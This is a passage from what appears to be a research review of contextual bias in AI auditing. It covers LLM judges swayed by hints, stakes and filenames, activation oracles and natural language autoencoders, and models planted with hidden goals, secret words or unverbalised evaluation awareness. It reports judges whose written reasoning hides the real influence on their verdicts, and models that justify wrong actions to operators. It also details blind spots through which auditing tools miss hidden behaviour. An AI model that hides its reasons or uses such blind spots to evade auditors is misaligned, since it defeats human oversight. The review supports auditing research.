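The two numbers in each cell are close, so the hints made the models more or less willing to flag code without making them better at recognising flaws. Models often switched a verdict to "vulnerable" without identifying the actual flaw. An auditor who saw only the flawed code would think the alarming introduction had helped.

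Every model caught more flaws when the introduction stressed damage than when it stressed the benefit of clearing safe code. On average, stressing that benefit lowered detection by about 25 points compared with a neutral prompt, while stressing damage left it roughly unchanged. If the same holds for audits, a brief about avoiding needless delays to a release could do more harm than one that stresses danger.

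Other hints had less predictable effects. GPT 5.2 caught fewer flaws when the hint was an earlier verdict of "vulnerable" than when it was "safe", so nobody can correct for a hint by assuming the model followed it.

The task in the experiment with named authors was very hard. Half of all the pieces had a flaw, and among the pieces that the models flagged, the share was only 49% to 55%. The models were therefore close to guessing, so context could easily sway their judgments. The description of the author also had about twice as much effect on judgments about flaws that take reasoning to find as on judgments about flaws that a reviewer can recognise by their pattern. Human examiners are likewise more easily swayed by context when the evidence is ambiguous.

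More evidence can reduce the effect. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the framing of news headlines changed four Chinese models' judgements of how misleading and how severe the headlines were. Giving the models the full article reduced the bias in the severity judgements by 54% to 80%.

### Earlier scores and famous names

In their main experiment, Kapetanovic and colleagues had eight models grade 20 fixed texts about 192,000 times in total. In one condition, the prompt included an earlier score, which the researchers had picked at random from below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores in this condition. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell by 0.7 points on average, and the share of texts it passed fell by 22 percentage points. The earlier score may not account for the whole drop, because the prompt also mentioned a repeat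 attempt and the researchers did not test an irrelevant number in the score's place.

They then tested GPT-4.1 on 441 real marketing messages that people had checked for compliance with content rules. An older classifier had labelled 222 of them wrongly. GPT-4.1 corrected 22% of these errors when it did not see the old label, and 11% when it did. For the other 219 messages, they showed GPT-4.1 a made-up wrong label. It had judged 167 of these correctly on its own, but switched to the wrong label on 17 of those 167. A reviewer who reads an audit's conclusion before its evidence is in a similar position.

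In this second test, a warning to disregard earlier verdicts reduced the estimated loss of accuracy to zero. But the same warning did not reduce the drop in scores when it was tried on one of the 20 texts. Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased that drop from 0.43 to 0.63 points.

Most of these models are now old. *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon by having them grade the writing in four unpublished texts under six filenames, such as "Document_from_Chen" or "Document_from_Claude". Across 10,944 gradings, the average effect of a name was mostly 0.1 to 0.2 points out of 10. This is modest compared with the shifts of about 12 percentage points that Popov cites from a similar 2025 experiment by Saraf and colleagues.

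Individual texts show larger effects than the averages, in both directions. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave an exam answer 0.75 points more when the filename credited Claude than when it credited a rival model, but gave an article about chess 0.49 points less. The largest gap between two filenames for one text was 0.85 points, nearly half the difference between that model's average marks for the best and worst texts. Four texts are too few to show which features of a text decide the direction. An auditor who read only the averages would conclude that names hardly matter, which could be wrong for the transcript that decides a case.

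### Stated stakes, and reasons that leave them out

A judge in an audit may also know what will happen to a target model that fails. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three models label the same 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe under four prompts. One prompt was neutral. Each of the others added one consequence: low-scoring models would be retrained, low-scoring models would be permanently shut down, or high-scoring models would be released to millions of users.

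The largest shift was in a version of DeepSeek-R1, which labelled 33.1% of borderline harmful answers unsafe with the neutral prompt and 23.3% when the prompt included the sentence about millions of users. This is strange, because the prospect of wide release should make a judge stricter, if it has any effect. The researchers suggest that any mention of consequences may make a judge more lenient.

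The detailed results are less consistent than the paper's summary of them. On HarmBench, one of the two safety benchmarks, 30 of the 36 comparisons with the neutral prompt showed a shift towards leniency and 3 showed a shift towards strictness. On the other, WildGuard, 16 showed a shift towards leniency and 13 towards strictness, mostly by less than three points. The paper's combined averages for the two benchmarks do not match these figures. The experiment is good evidence that stakes can affect a judge, but weak evidence for a general tendency to leniency.

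The DeepSeek-R1 judge writes out its reasoning before each verdict, and a keyword search of 4,560 of these passages found no mention of the stakes. A keyword search can miss an unusual paraphrase, but *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports a similar result. Judges in that study most preferred answers labeled as an expert's, followed by those attributed to an ordinary person, a language model and an unknown source, but their written reasons rarely mentioned the label. So an auditor can't rule out contextual bias by reading a judge's explanation.

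### Explaining an action that was wrong

A question can imply an expected answer even if the prompt contains no label, score or threat. Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026), in *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, studied a program that raises or lowers electricity generation to follow demand on the German grid. At each step, a language model received the program's estimates and chosen action, and wrote one sentence explaining the choice to the human operator.

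For each model, the researchers picked 20 steps at which the program had acted in the wrong direction. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified 16 of the 20 wrong actions, and Gemini justified 19. The figures in these explanations were accurate, but the models presented the wrong actions as sensible, for instance as caution about costs.

Raval and colleagues asked the LLM why the program chose the action, which assumes that the program had a good reason, and told the LLM to focus on practical implications, "not the math". They concede that a critic could say they asked for a justification and got one. They reply that real deployments use prompts like this, which is fair, but it leaves open how much of the failure comes from the wording. They say a comparison with a neutral prompt, one asking whether the action was consistent with the observed state, would settle the matter, but they did not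 run it.

The neutral comparison also matters because the models may have lacked the information to recognise some of the errors, in which case they would have approved those actions under a neutral prompt as well. The researchers counted an action as wrong if demand then moved the other way and the program's own planner had rated an opposite action more highly. The models received a forecast of demand, but not the actual demand or the planner's ratings. The sample is also weak, because the 20 steps came from a period of about eight days and the researchers have no adequate record of how they selected them.

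An auditor makes the same kind of request by asking a model why the target model lied in a transcript, rather than whether it lied.

### An auditing agent that searched in the wrong place

In all these experiments, the researchers supplied the expectation. An auditing agent can also get one from its own training. The clearest example comes from the 2026 work on NLAs, in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigate a version of the model from the 2025 auditing game. They picked Sonnet 4.6 because it had no knowledge of the published game. They asked the agent to find the root cause of the target model's misalignment, so the brief presupposed that the model was misaligned.

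Pretraining is the first round of training, on general text, and post-training covers the later rounds. The planted documents were in the pretraining data, and the target model learned from the post-training data to exploit the errors that those documents described. Some agents could search both sets of data, while others could search only the pretraining data.

Agents with less data won more often. Agents with all the data mainly searched the post-training data. Agents with only the pretraining data often searched for "reward model" or something similar and found the planted documents almost immediately. Access to an NLA did not help these agents further.

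Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the agent started with a strong prior belief that misalignment comes from post-training. This belief was sensible and half right here, because post-training did instil the habits. But to win, an agent had to show that the target model knew its habits exploited documented errors, and the pretraining documents described those errors explicitly.

The researchers inferred this prior from the agents' searches and did not test it separately. The extra data may also have distracted the agents by giving them more to read. An experimenter could separate these explanations by leaving all the data available and adding a sentence to the brief saying that the cause could lie in any stage of training. If the agents then did as well as those with only the pretraining data, the prior would be the likelier explanation.

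This mistake is harder to notice than a misjudged transcript because the final report does not show what the search missed, as with the digital forensic examiners Sunde and Dror studied. If an auditing agent's search log is kept, someone can at least check where the agent looked.

### A paired test with and without the context

Researchers can measure contextual bias much more directly in a language model than in a person. Dror had to disguise experts' old cases as new ones, but a researcher testing a model can remove the context, run the same case again in a fresh conversation and compare the verdicts.

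For an LLM judge, a good test could work as follows:

1. Collect a fixed set of transcripts from models with a planted flaw and models without one, including some ambiguous transcripts.
2. Write a neutral prompt and two copies that each add one sentence, one suggesting a flaw and the other suggesting that the model is sound. A third copy with an irrelevant sentence of similar length shows whether any extra text has an effect.
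3. Fix the version of the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) found that a replacement judge can rank the same items in a different order, so a change of version could look like an effect of context.
4. Present the transcripts as the real audit would. In a small check on one text, Popov found that a filename crediting Claude raised the mark when the text was in the prompt, and lowered it when the model opened the text as a file.
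5. Run every transcript several times under each prompt, in random order and in separate conversations, with two full sets of runs for the neutral prompt.

The researcher then compares the verdicts transcript by transcript. Suppose the judge flags *b* of *N* transcripts only with the hint and *c* only without it. The net shift is (*b* − *c*)/*N*. If the hint has no net effect, each changed verdict is equally likely to go either way. Under that assumption, McNemar's exact test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as *b* to *c*.

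Shahriar and colleagues used this test in their code experiment. GPT 5.2 caught 23 flaws only when the prompt named the senior engineer as the author, and 5 only when it named the new graduate. In 28 flips of a fair coin, a split that uneven would come up about once in 1,000 tries. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 the numbers were 15 and 12, which is consistent with no net effect.

Yet 27 of Claude's verdicts changed. Shahriar and colleagues believe that two opposite effects cancelled out, but some of these changes may be random error. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), a judge compared answers from two closely matched models, and 21.2% of the outcomes changed on an identical rerun. The two neutral sets in the paired test show how often the judge being tested changes its verdicts without a hint. If 20% of verdicts change between the neutral sets and 21% change when the researcher adds the hint, the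 hint probably had very little effect.

The researcher should also analyse the flawed and sound models separately. A hint that raises the flag rate equally in both makes the judge more likely to flag any model, but no better at telling flawed models from sound ones. In a real audit nobody knows which models are sound, but comparing verdicts with and without the hint is still useful, because a verdict that depends on an irrelevant sentence deserves little trust, whichever version is correct.

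Testing a judge this way is cheap, as Popov's 10,944 gradings cost about $36 in total. Testing an auditing agent takes a bigger experiment because the agent chooses its own evidence, so a researcher has to repeat whole investigations under each brief and count how many reports name the suggested flaw. AuditBench would be a convenient place to start, since Sheshadri and colleagues released its target models and an investigator agent that accepts different tools. But all of those models have a planted behaviour, so the researcher would have to add ordinary models to measure false alarms.

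A paired test cannot detect an expectation that the model learned in training, because the model has that expectation with or without the hint. Using a different model may not help if it has learned the same expectation. The NLA researchers noticed their agent's apparent belief about post-training only because they had varied which data it could search.

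## Do tools that explain activations read the model or the question?

Tools that explain activations draw on both the model's activations and the question, and their answers do not show how much came from each. An activation explainer is a language model, so it can write a plausible description using little information from the activations. In some tests, these tools have recovered secrets that appear nowhere in the target model's text. In others, they gave the same answer when the activations changed, or a good answer when given no activations.

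### How an activation oracle works

An activation oracle is usually a copy of the target model, or of the model that the target was trained from, with a small set of extra weights that researchers train so that it can answer questions about activations. A language model processes text in a series of stages, called layers, and each layer produces its own activations. The auditor runs the target model on some text and records the activations at one layer, then writes a separate prompt for the oracle containing a row of placeholder symbols and a question in plain English.

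The software adds one recorded activation at each placeholder. An activation has a direction and a length, like an arrow. If *h* is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder and *v* is the recorded one, the oracle continues with

*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v* / ‖*v*‖

where ‖*h*‖ is the length of *h*. The formula keeps the direction of *v* and rescales it to the length of *h*, so that no recorded activation is too faint or too strong. The oracle then writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Both the question and the added activations affect every token, and nothing in the design limits how much the question contributes.

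Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples of three kinds. In some, the oracle answers questions about the instructions a model received at the start of a conversation, such as "What is the assistant's tone?" In others, it answers yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement is true. In the largest group, about 600,000 examples, it predicts up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the recorded activations. None of these examples teaches the oracle to find hidden goals, so an auditor has to hope that its training carries over to that task. The training also doesn't teach the oracle to express doubt, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that it often answers when its confidence is low.

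The skill carries over to some extent. On the task of naming a secret word, the oracle was right 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. In another test, the researchers trained models on invented biographies of 100 people, then gave the oracle activations from a sentence containing only a person's name. It named the right favourite food, sport and so on about 14% of the time for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. An untrained copy of the open models scored about 5%. The oracle was made from the model as it was before training on the biographies, so it could not have got these facts from its own training. This is good evidence that oracles get some information from activations, though they are wrong most of the time.

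### How a natural language autoencoder works

An NLA consists of two models, both of which start as copies of the target model. The verbaliser receives one activation inside a fixed prompt that asks for a description. The reconstructor receives only the description and has to produce the original activation. Training reduces the reconstruction loss, which is the average squared distance between the two:

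*L* = average of ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

Here *h* is the original activation, *z* is the description and *R*(*z*) is the reconstruction. Researchers usually report the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 − *L*/*V*, where *V* is the loss from always guessing the average activation. A score of 0 means the reconstructions are no better than that guess, and 1 means they are perfect. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied reached scores of 0.6 to 0.8.

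During training, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and those that lead to better reconstructions become more likely. It produces nonsense unless it is first trained on the summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers got those summaries by asking Claude what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a text. They admit that this prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases.

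The loss does not require a description to be true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while misdescribing what the activation does. Similarly, the nickname "Lofty" can identify a man who is short. Yet according to *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), the reconstruction score is the main criterion NLA users apply.

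The score can also miss true information, as Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) illustrate in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. Suppose an activation has length 1 and is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. A description that correctly narrows this to "east or west" rules out half the possibilities, but east and west average to zero, so the reconstructor's best guess is no better than before. The lowest possible loss for a description is 2 − 2‖*μ*‖, where *μ* is the average of the activations that fit it. Here that is 2 with or without the description, so the verbaliser gets no reward for providing it.

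### What the question contributes

The clearest test of wording used a trivial problem. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, told Qwen3-8B that a car wash was 100 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive there. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs. Jo took 16 of those runs and gave an oracle the activations from the place where the recommendation appeared. Then Jo changed only the question:

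| Question to the oracle | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| "What answer is this model going to give?" | 2 of 16 |
| "What is the model recommending?" | 7 of 16 |
| "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" | 11 of 16 |

An auditor who asked only the first question would have concluded that the activations contained no answer. The third question works much better, but it also supplies the two possible answers, and the oracle is biased towards "drive". When Jo gave it activations from unrelated prompts, on topics such as philosophy and recipes, it answered "drive" in 19 of 23 clear cases. An answer of "walk" is therefore more informative than "drive", which is very weak evidence. Just before the recommendation, the oracle answered "walk" in 15 of 22 runs, including five of the six in which the model went on to recommend driving. The samples are tiny, but the method is sound, and an auditor could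 copy it in an afternoon.

Other oracles have similar biases. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found that oracles built on Qwen models often answer "No" whatever the question. On a test of whether a model had changed its answer to please the user, the original oracle was right half the time, which is no better than chance. Its probabilities for "Yes" and "No" were much more informative, with a true case scoring higher for "Yes" than a false case 83% of the time. A researcher with many cases can use these probabilities to rank them, but an auditor who asks one oracle whether one model is hiding something learns almost nothing from the answer "No".

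Activation oracles sometimes repeat the question instead of answering it. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) asked oracles for the secret word in a text, and many of the wrong answers were words like "secret" and "password". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings of a question raised or lowered scores by about 10%. For example, they compared "Why did the assistant answer with this?" with "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?", which suggests a motive. The researchers think their basic training recipe probably made the problem worse.

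### Asking in both orders

When a question offers two options, the answer can be biased towards whichever comes first. One remedy is to ask the question with the options in both orders and average the results. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They had trained a model to put the sign § in its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They asked an oracle whether the model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment (ordinary use), then asked again with the options swapped.

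Let *m* be the oracle's preference for "evaluation" over "deployment" and let *b* be the advantage of being named first. The score is *m* + *b* when "evaluation" comes first and *m* − *b* when it comes second. Averaging the two scores removes the effect of order and leaves *m*, provided *b* is the same size both times. It doesn't remove a preference for one of the words themselves, like the one for "drive", because that preference is part of *m*. To detect it, an auditor has to ask the same question about unrelated text.

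The oracle did poorly even with these precautions. The researchers measured how well each way of asking separated runs that contained the sign from runs that did not, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The best of 18 ways of asking reached a median of 0.632 across four benchmarks. With the oracle's special training switched off, the best reached 0.580, so the training had added little. The version that scored 0.632 used a single order, with "deployment" first, and the researchers chose it after seeing the scores, so that figure is probably slightly too high. Simple classifiers trained on activations did not do much better, with a best median of 0.661.

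### Text inversion

Activations contain a lot of information about the nearby text, and most of an oracle's training examples reward it for recovering that text. Researchers call this recovery text inversion. If the target model has just written that it is unsure about a sum, and the oracle reports uncertainty about a sum, the oracle may have recovered only that sentence, which an auditor can read without an oracle.

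Bauer and colleagues designed their oracles in response to tests that other researchers ran on the original oracles earlier in 2026. One test kept the text fixed and varied the problem being solved. The researchers wrote 25 pairs of problems, each with one complete version and one missing a necessary fact, such as a swimming pool described only by its floor area instead of its length and width. They picked 54 neutral fragments of the target model's solutions, such as "No, because it's a", that could appear in a solution to either version. The oracle received activations from the same fragment for both versions and had to judge whether information was missing.

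The tool gave the same classification in 53 of the 54 cases. It never correctly identified the missing fact, and it reported missing information 59% of the time when nothing was missing. These results are strong evidence against the tool only if the target model's activations at those fragments differ in some relevant way. They may not differ if the model never detected the gap. A simple classifier trained to separate the two sets of activations would have shown whether the information was there.

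The results of a second test, in which researchers asked an oracle why a reasoning model wrote "Wait" and changed course, are harder to excuse. About 10% of the oracle's answers were correct and specific, and a language model could work out about half of those from the preceding text alone. The researchers then edited the earlier reasoning in 15 cases so that the model changed course for a new reason at exactly the same words. Every time the oracle updated its answer correctly, it was repeating a keyword from just before those words.

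But the same researchers found a result that text inversion cannot explain. They pushed a model's activations towards the idea of pirates, so slightly that its text hardly changed. The oracle detected the change, but a language model reading the text did not. Jo's results support the same conclusion. The oracle answered "walk" for 64 of the 102 sets of activations recorded at places where that word did not appear. The wider context mattered, though. Where only "walk" appeared within 25 tokens, the oracle gave that answer 12 times out of 13.

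### What the explainer already knows

An explainer made from the target model starts with everything the target learned in training. If its output includes a secret, the secret may have come from the explainer's own weights rather than from the activations it was given.

Qwen3 models know about subjects that the Chinese government censors, but often refuse to discuss them or give false answers. The researchers who ran the tests on missing information tried an oracle on three such subjects: the persecution of Falun Gong, the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989 and the detention of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. The oracle described what the model was leaving out, but it produced the censored facts even more readily when asked the same questions without any activations. Its descriptions therefore don't show that it was reading the activations. Training the oracle to answer questions had apparently made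 it less likely to censor its own answers.

Three subjects are too few to estimate a general rate, but one such result is enough to show that the problem exists. The oracle's statements were true, and the target model was withholding that information, so someone who checked only for accuracy would have counted this as a successful reading of the activations.

The comparison with no activations is therefore the first thing to ask for when an oracle finds something interesting. It needs two versions, because text inversion and prior knowledge are different problems:

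- To see what comes from the question and the oracle's own weights, the auditor asks the same question with no activations, or with activations from unrelated text.
- To see what the text alone reveals, the auditor gives the transcript to an ordinary copy of the model and asks it the same question.

For the second comparison, *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports that on some standard tasks, descriptions of activations added nothing beyond what the explainer could get from the input text. Bauer and colleagues trained a model on the text instead of the activations and saw similar performance, though they don't consider that single run strong evidence. They also found that the original oracle did better with more activations. When it had to explain why a model was about to change course, it scored 1.26 out of 5 from the last activation alone and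 2.10 from the last 50. The higher score beat that of an ordinary model given the full text.

The secret-word task has the no-activation comparison built in. Torrielli and colleagues point out that, without activations, an oracle's input is identical for all 20 secret words, so it could be right at most one time in 20. All four oracles they tested did much better.

### Confabulation in NLA descriptions

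An NLA isn't given a question it could copy from, but its descriptions still contain fabricated claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check the claims in NLA descriptions against the text the target model was processing. They found that a substantial share of the claims were false, and that this share stayed roughly flat through training.

The errors follow patterns that an auditor can use. Claims about the theme of a text were right more often than claims about names or quotations. Given a passage on Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true than claims that appeared once. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, losing a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than losing a false one, but the difference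 was too noisy for an auditor to use it to decide which claims in a given description to believe.

Lek and colleagues report worse figures. For the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, the source text did not support, or contradicted, between 76% and 93% of the claims. They also trained new NLAs on three open models using the same method, and these confabulated more as their reconstruction improved. One source text gave Jonn Hart as the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the NLA's description gave the real name as Kristopher Ellis, then the surname as Scott Gellell, then the full name as Tracy Ellzell.

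These percentages may include correct claims, because Lek and colleagues count a claim as unsupported if the text does not state or imply it. A correct statement about what the model was planning to write would therefore count against the NLA. The descriptions were still useful, since a second language model that saw only the description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Even false details can apparently carry true information. For example, the reconstructor can still learn from a wrong surname that the passage is about somebody's surname.

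Different training may fix part of this problem. Lek and colleagues trained another version, Flow-NLA, whose reward also covers cases like the one with east and west. On Gemma-3-12B, 61% of its claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text, compared with 78% for the standard method, and its descriptions were about as useful.

### Does an unprompted description deserve more weight?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that an NLA can reveal things nobody asked about, and their best example is a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply, and before anything in the prompt plausibly suggested it. The researchers later traced the behavior to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. Nobody would have thought to ask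 an oracle about Russian at the start. Even if someone had asked whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker, the oracle could have guessed "yes" from the question alone.

A tool's statement is evidence for a hypothesis to the extent that the tool produces it more often when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an oracle answers "yes" to the question about Russian 90% of the time when that is correct and 45% of the time when it isn't. A "yes" then doubles the odds. A leading question weakens this evidence by making false "yes" answers more common. If an NLA mentions Russian in half of the true cases and 1% of the false ones, a mention multiplies the odds by 50, even though the NLA misses half of the true cases.

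I find this convincing, provided that the NLA rarely mentions the subject when it is irrelevant, which has to be measured for each subject. An NLA tends towards certain themes, some of which come from the target model's weights and some from the summaries in its first round of training. Lek and colleagues cite a July 2026 study by Zhang and Turner in which NLAs with different starting points reconstructed activations about equally well, but their descriptions differed in plausibility. So the starting point affects what an NLA writes, and we can't detect that effect from a good reconstruction score.

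The risk of wrongly flagging a transcript also grows with the number of descriptions checked. To test whether Claude Opus 4.6 privately suspected it was being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of them mentioned an evaluation. If an NLA wrongly mentioned an evaluation in 1% of descriptions, and the errors were independent, it would flag about 39% of transcripts in which the model had no such suspicion (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

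The researchers' comparisons were reassuring, and they support the conclusions more than the absence of a question does. Only two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts were flagged, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. On 10 of 16 actual evaluations, the rate was above 5%, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its own words. In the Russian case, other foreign languages hardly appeared in the descriptions.

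An auditor's expectations can also bias the audit after the NLA has produced its descriptions. An auditor who suspects deception and searches thousands of descriptions for the word "deceive" may find matches even if the model isn't deceptive. The remedy is to run the same search on descriptions from a model or a set of transcripts where they don't suspect deception.

### What NLAs have achieved

The auditing game is the best evidence that NLAs help agents find a hidden goal. Agents without the training data won more than four times as often with an NLA as with other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, applied the NLA to the reply, and found descriptions of this as a known reward-model bias. Some descriptions named the fictitious Oxford study from the planted documents. NLAs did not help agents find significantly more of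 the individual habits.

The researchers had trained this NLA on ordinary text without the planted documents, but they had made it from the audited model, so its weights already contained what those documents taught. It could therefore have mentioned reward models without using the activations. However, NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned specific habits but not reward models. If the weights alone were responsible, the choice of layer should have mattered less.

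The distinction hardly matters to an auditor who only wants to find the flaw, because the knowledge in those weights is the target model's own. But it matters a great deal when claiming that the model was thinking about reward models while it wrote the recipe.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also test descriptions more directly. They change a word in a description, use the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and add the difference to the target model's activations. When they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description of a half-finished rhyme, the model changed its rhyme to match about half the time. In another experiment, the model was giving even numbers against the user's request because its instructions contained a reward for them. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made it give odd numbers more often. If editing a description changes the model's behaviour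 in a predictable way, the description must be connected to something in the model. Few audits will have time to test every claim this way. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also found that none of the interpretability techniques it tested improved an agent's predictions of how models respond to edited prompts.

### Better oracles and better confidence

Bauer and colleagues retrained oracles with questions about a model's own reasoning, chosen to be hard to answer from the nearby text. They also gave the oracles activations from five layers at once. On their benchmark, where 0 is chance, the score rose from 0.244 to 0.435. The new oracles are less vague and invent less, but the researchers call the gains in capability marginal and say the oracles still hallucinate frequently.

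Asking an oracle how confident it is doesn't help an auditor decide which of its answers to trust. Torrielli and colleagues tested four oracles on 6,000 cases per method. One gave its confidence as 100 out of 100 on nearly every case, and another reported higher confidence on average when it was wrong.

Asking the same question repeatedly works better. Bauer and colleagues took ten answers to each secret-word question and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed, which was 19.4% of them. Of those answers, 94.3% were right, compared with 46.6% before filtering. Torrielli and colleagues likewise found that agreement among 20 answers was the most reliable guide to confidence in free text. But like pooling audit runs, this only deals with random error. If an oracle answers "No" to everything, its answers will pass the agreement filter even when they are wrong.

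The most accurate method was to have the oracle score each of the 20 possible words instead of writing free text. In tests by Torrielli and colleagues, it chose correctly this way in 53% to 65% of cases, depending on the oracle, compared with 22% to 43% when it wrote its own answer. Its confidence was also much more informative. So oracles contain information that is missing from their free-text answers, and a closed question can extract it.

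An auditor looking for an unknown goal has no such list. Torrielli and colleagues call this the hardest case and the most important one. The auditor could list the goals they suspect, but the method always picks something from the list, even if the true goal isn't on it. This problem didn't arise with the secret word, which was always on the list. Before giving much weight to the top choice, the auditor would need to add some dull alternatives to the list and try the method on models with none of the listed goals.

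### Blind spots

Besides reporting things that are not there, an explainer can also learn to leave things out. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained oracles on activations from models that were each hiding a word, such as "leaf" or "moon". In the clearest condition, oracles trained on a model hiding a particular word found that word 35% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model hiding some other word and 94% for an oracle trained on the original model. The word was still detectable inside the oracle that had learned not to report it. With models trained to refuse all questions about their word, every oracle did worse and the gaps were smaller.

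Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues found the same effect with behaviours. An oracle built on a model with a fondness for Italian food rarely detected that fondness in related models, but could detect a fixation on submarines. An oracle built on the submarine model showed the reverse pattern. They suggest that if a trait is present in every training example and no correct answer depends on it, the oracle learns to ignore it.

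Most published tests avoid this problem by accident. Researchers start with a normal model, build the oracle from it, and then plant the flaw in a copy of the model. A developer may have no clean earlier version to start from, especially if the unwanted behaviour arose during pretraining. The oracle could then miss the flaw however neutrally the auditor phrased the question, and comparing its answers with and without activations would not reveal the omission either.

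NLAs may be less exposed, since the one in the auditing game came from the flawed model and still revealed the flaw. But a reconstructor can learn whatever is the same in every activation without help from the description, so training doesn't reward the verbaliser for mentioning it. The goal in the auditing game was easier to find because the mentions of reward models clustered at particular tokens. A goal that affected every activation in the same way could be much harder for an NLA to describe.

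## How does a tool's output change the judgement of whoever reads it?

A tool's output can change which evidence its readers examine, how it looks to them and when they stop searching. These changes often don't make the final judgement more accurate. Researchers have observed this in fingerprint examiners using computer searches, in people checking a chatbot's answers and in AI agents using interpretability tools.

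### Candidate lists and confidence scores

Fingerprint search software, like the FBI's in the Mayfield case, ranks candidates by how similar their prints are to the one from the crime scene. When a search finds the right person, that person is usually at the top of the list, so examiners have good reason to expect a match there.

In *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012) gave 23 fingerprint examiners a total of 3,680 ranked lists of 15 candidates as part of their normal casework, and varied the position of the matching print. Its position affected how often examiners wrongly excluded it or called it inconclusive. False identifications were more likely for candidates at the top of the list, and examiners made them even when the matching print was further down.

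This is stronger evidence than the fingerprint experiments with five and six participants, because each examiner worked through an average of 160 lists as part of their ordinary job. Some examiners have since proposed hiding the software's scores and shuffling the list. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* (Gibb and Riemen, 2023) describes a police agency whose examiners process the same mark independently and blindly.

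A confidence score can also change how the evidence looks. Stewart and Kukucka's 2025 face-recognition study tested such scores as well as biographical details. Participants compared a photograph of an armed robber with three faces that a computer program had supposedly picked out, with scores of 98, 90 and 84. The researchers had paired faces and scores at random. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the top-scoring face's similarity to the robber at 4.21 on average, compared with 3.58 and 3.20 for the others.

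Yet the scores had no visible effect on whom participants accused. The 110 who picked someone split about evenly among the three candidates. The biographical details, which barely changed the similarity ratings, had a large effect on the accusations. Of the 84 people who picked someone in that task, 51.2% chose the man with convictions for similar crimes, and 22.6% chose the man who had served in the Coast Guard. The remaining 26.2% chose the man who was in prison at the time of the robbery, presumably because they had not noticed the dates.

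Stewart and Kukucka suggest that a story may be more persuasive than a number. They also point out that the faces in the biographical task were all Black while most participants were white, and people find faces of another race harder to compare. In addition, the face with the score of 98 always came first, so its position may explain part of the higher rating. Even so, a tool may still influence an auditor whose verdict stays the same. The auditor might, for example, describe the transcript as more suspicious after seeing a high score.

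### People checking an AI's answers

An auditor often has to judge the output of a tool that can do things the auditor cannot. Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments in which participants knew that a model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

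In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave an initial answer with a probability, discussed the question with GPT-3.5 and then answered again. The researchers chose each person's questions so that GPT-3.5, when asked directly, got exactly three of the four right. Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after the conversation. They would have scored 75% by copying the model's direct answers.

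On average, the conversation multiplied the odds that participants gave to the model's answer by about 4.5 when that answer was right and by about 2.2 when it was wrong. Participants could therefore partly tell right answers from wrong ones, but they still moved toward the wrong ones. The researchers read the 72 conversations after which a participant answered correctly even though the model's direct answer had been wrong. In 20 of them, GPT-3.5 had simply supported the right answer during the conversation. In 40, the participant had drawn out contradictions, worked out the answer from several replies, or both.

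Half of the participants first read an argument for each answer, both written by GPT-3.5. They moved less towards the model's answer than the other half did, and they were more accurate when it was wrong. Overall, they did not improve significantly more (73% were right at the end, compared with 69%). The benefit on wrong answers came from an unplanned analysis, so it needs to be replicated, but it suggests that seeing the opposing case makes a reader harder to mislead.

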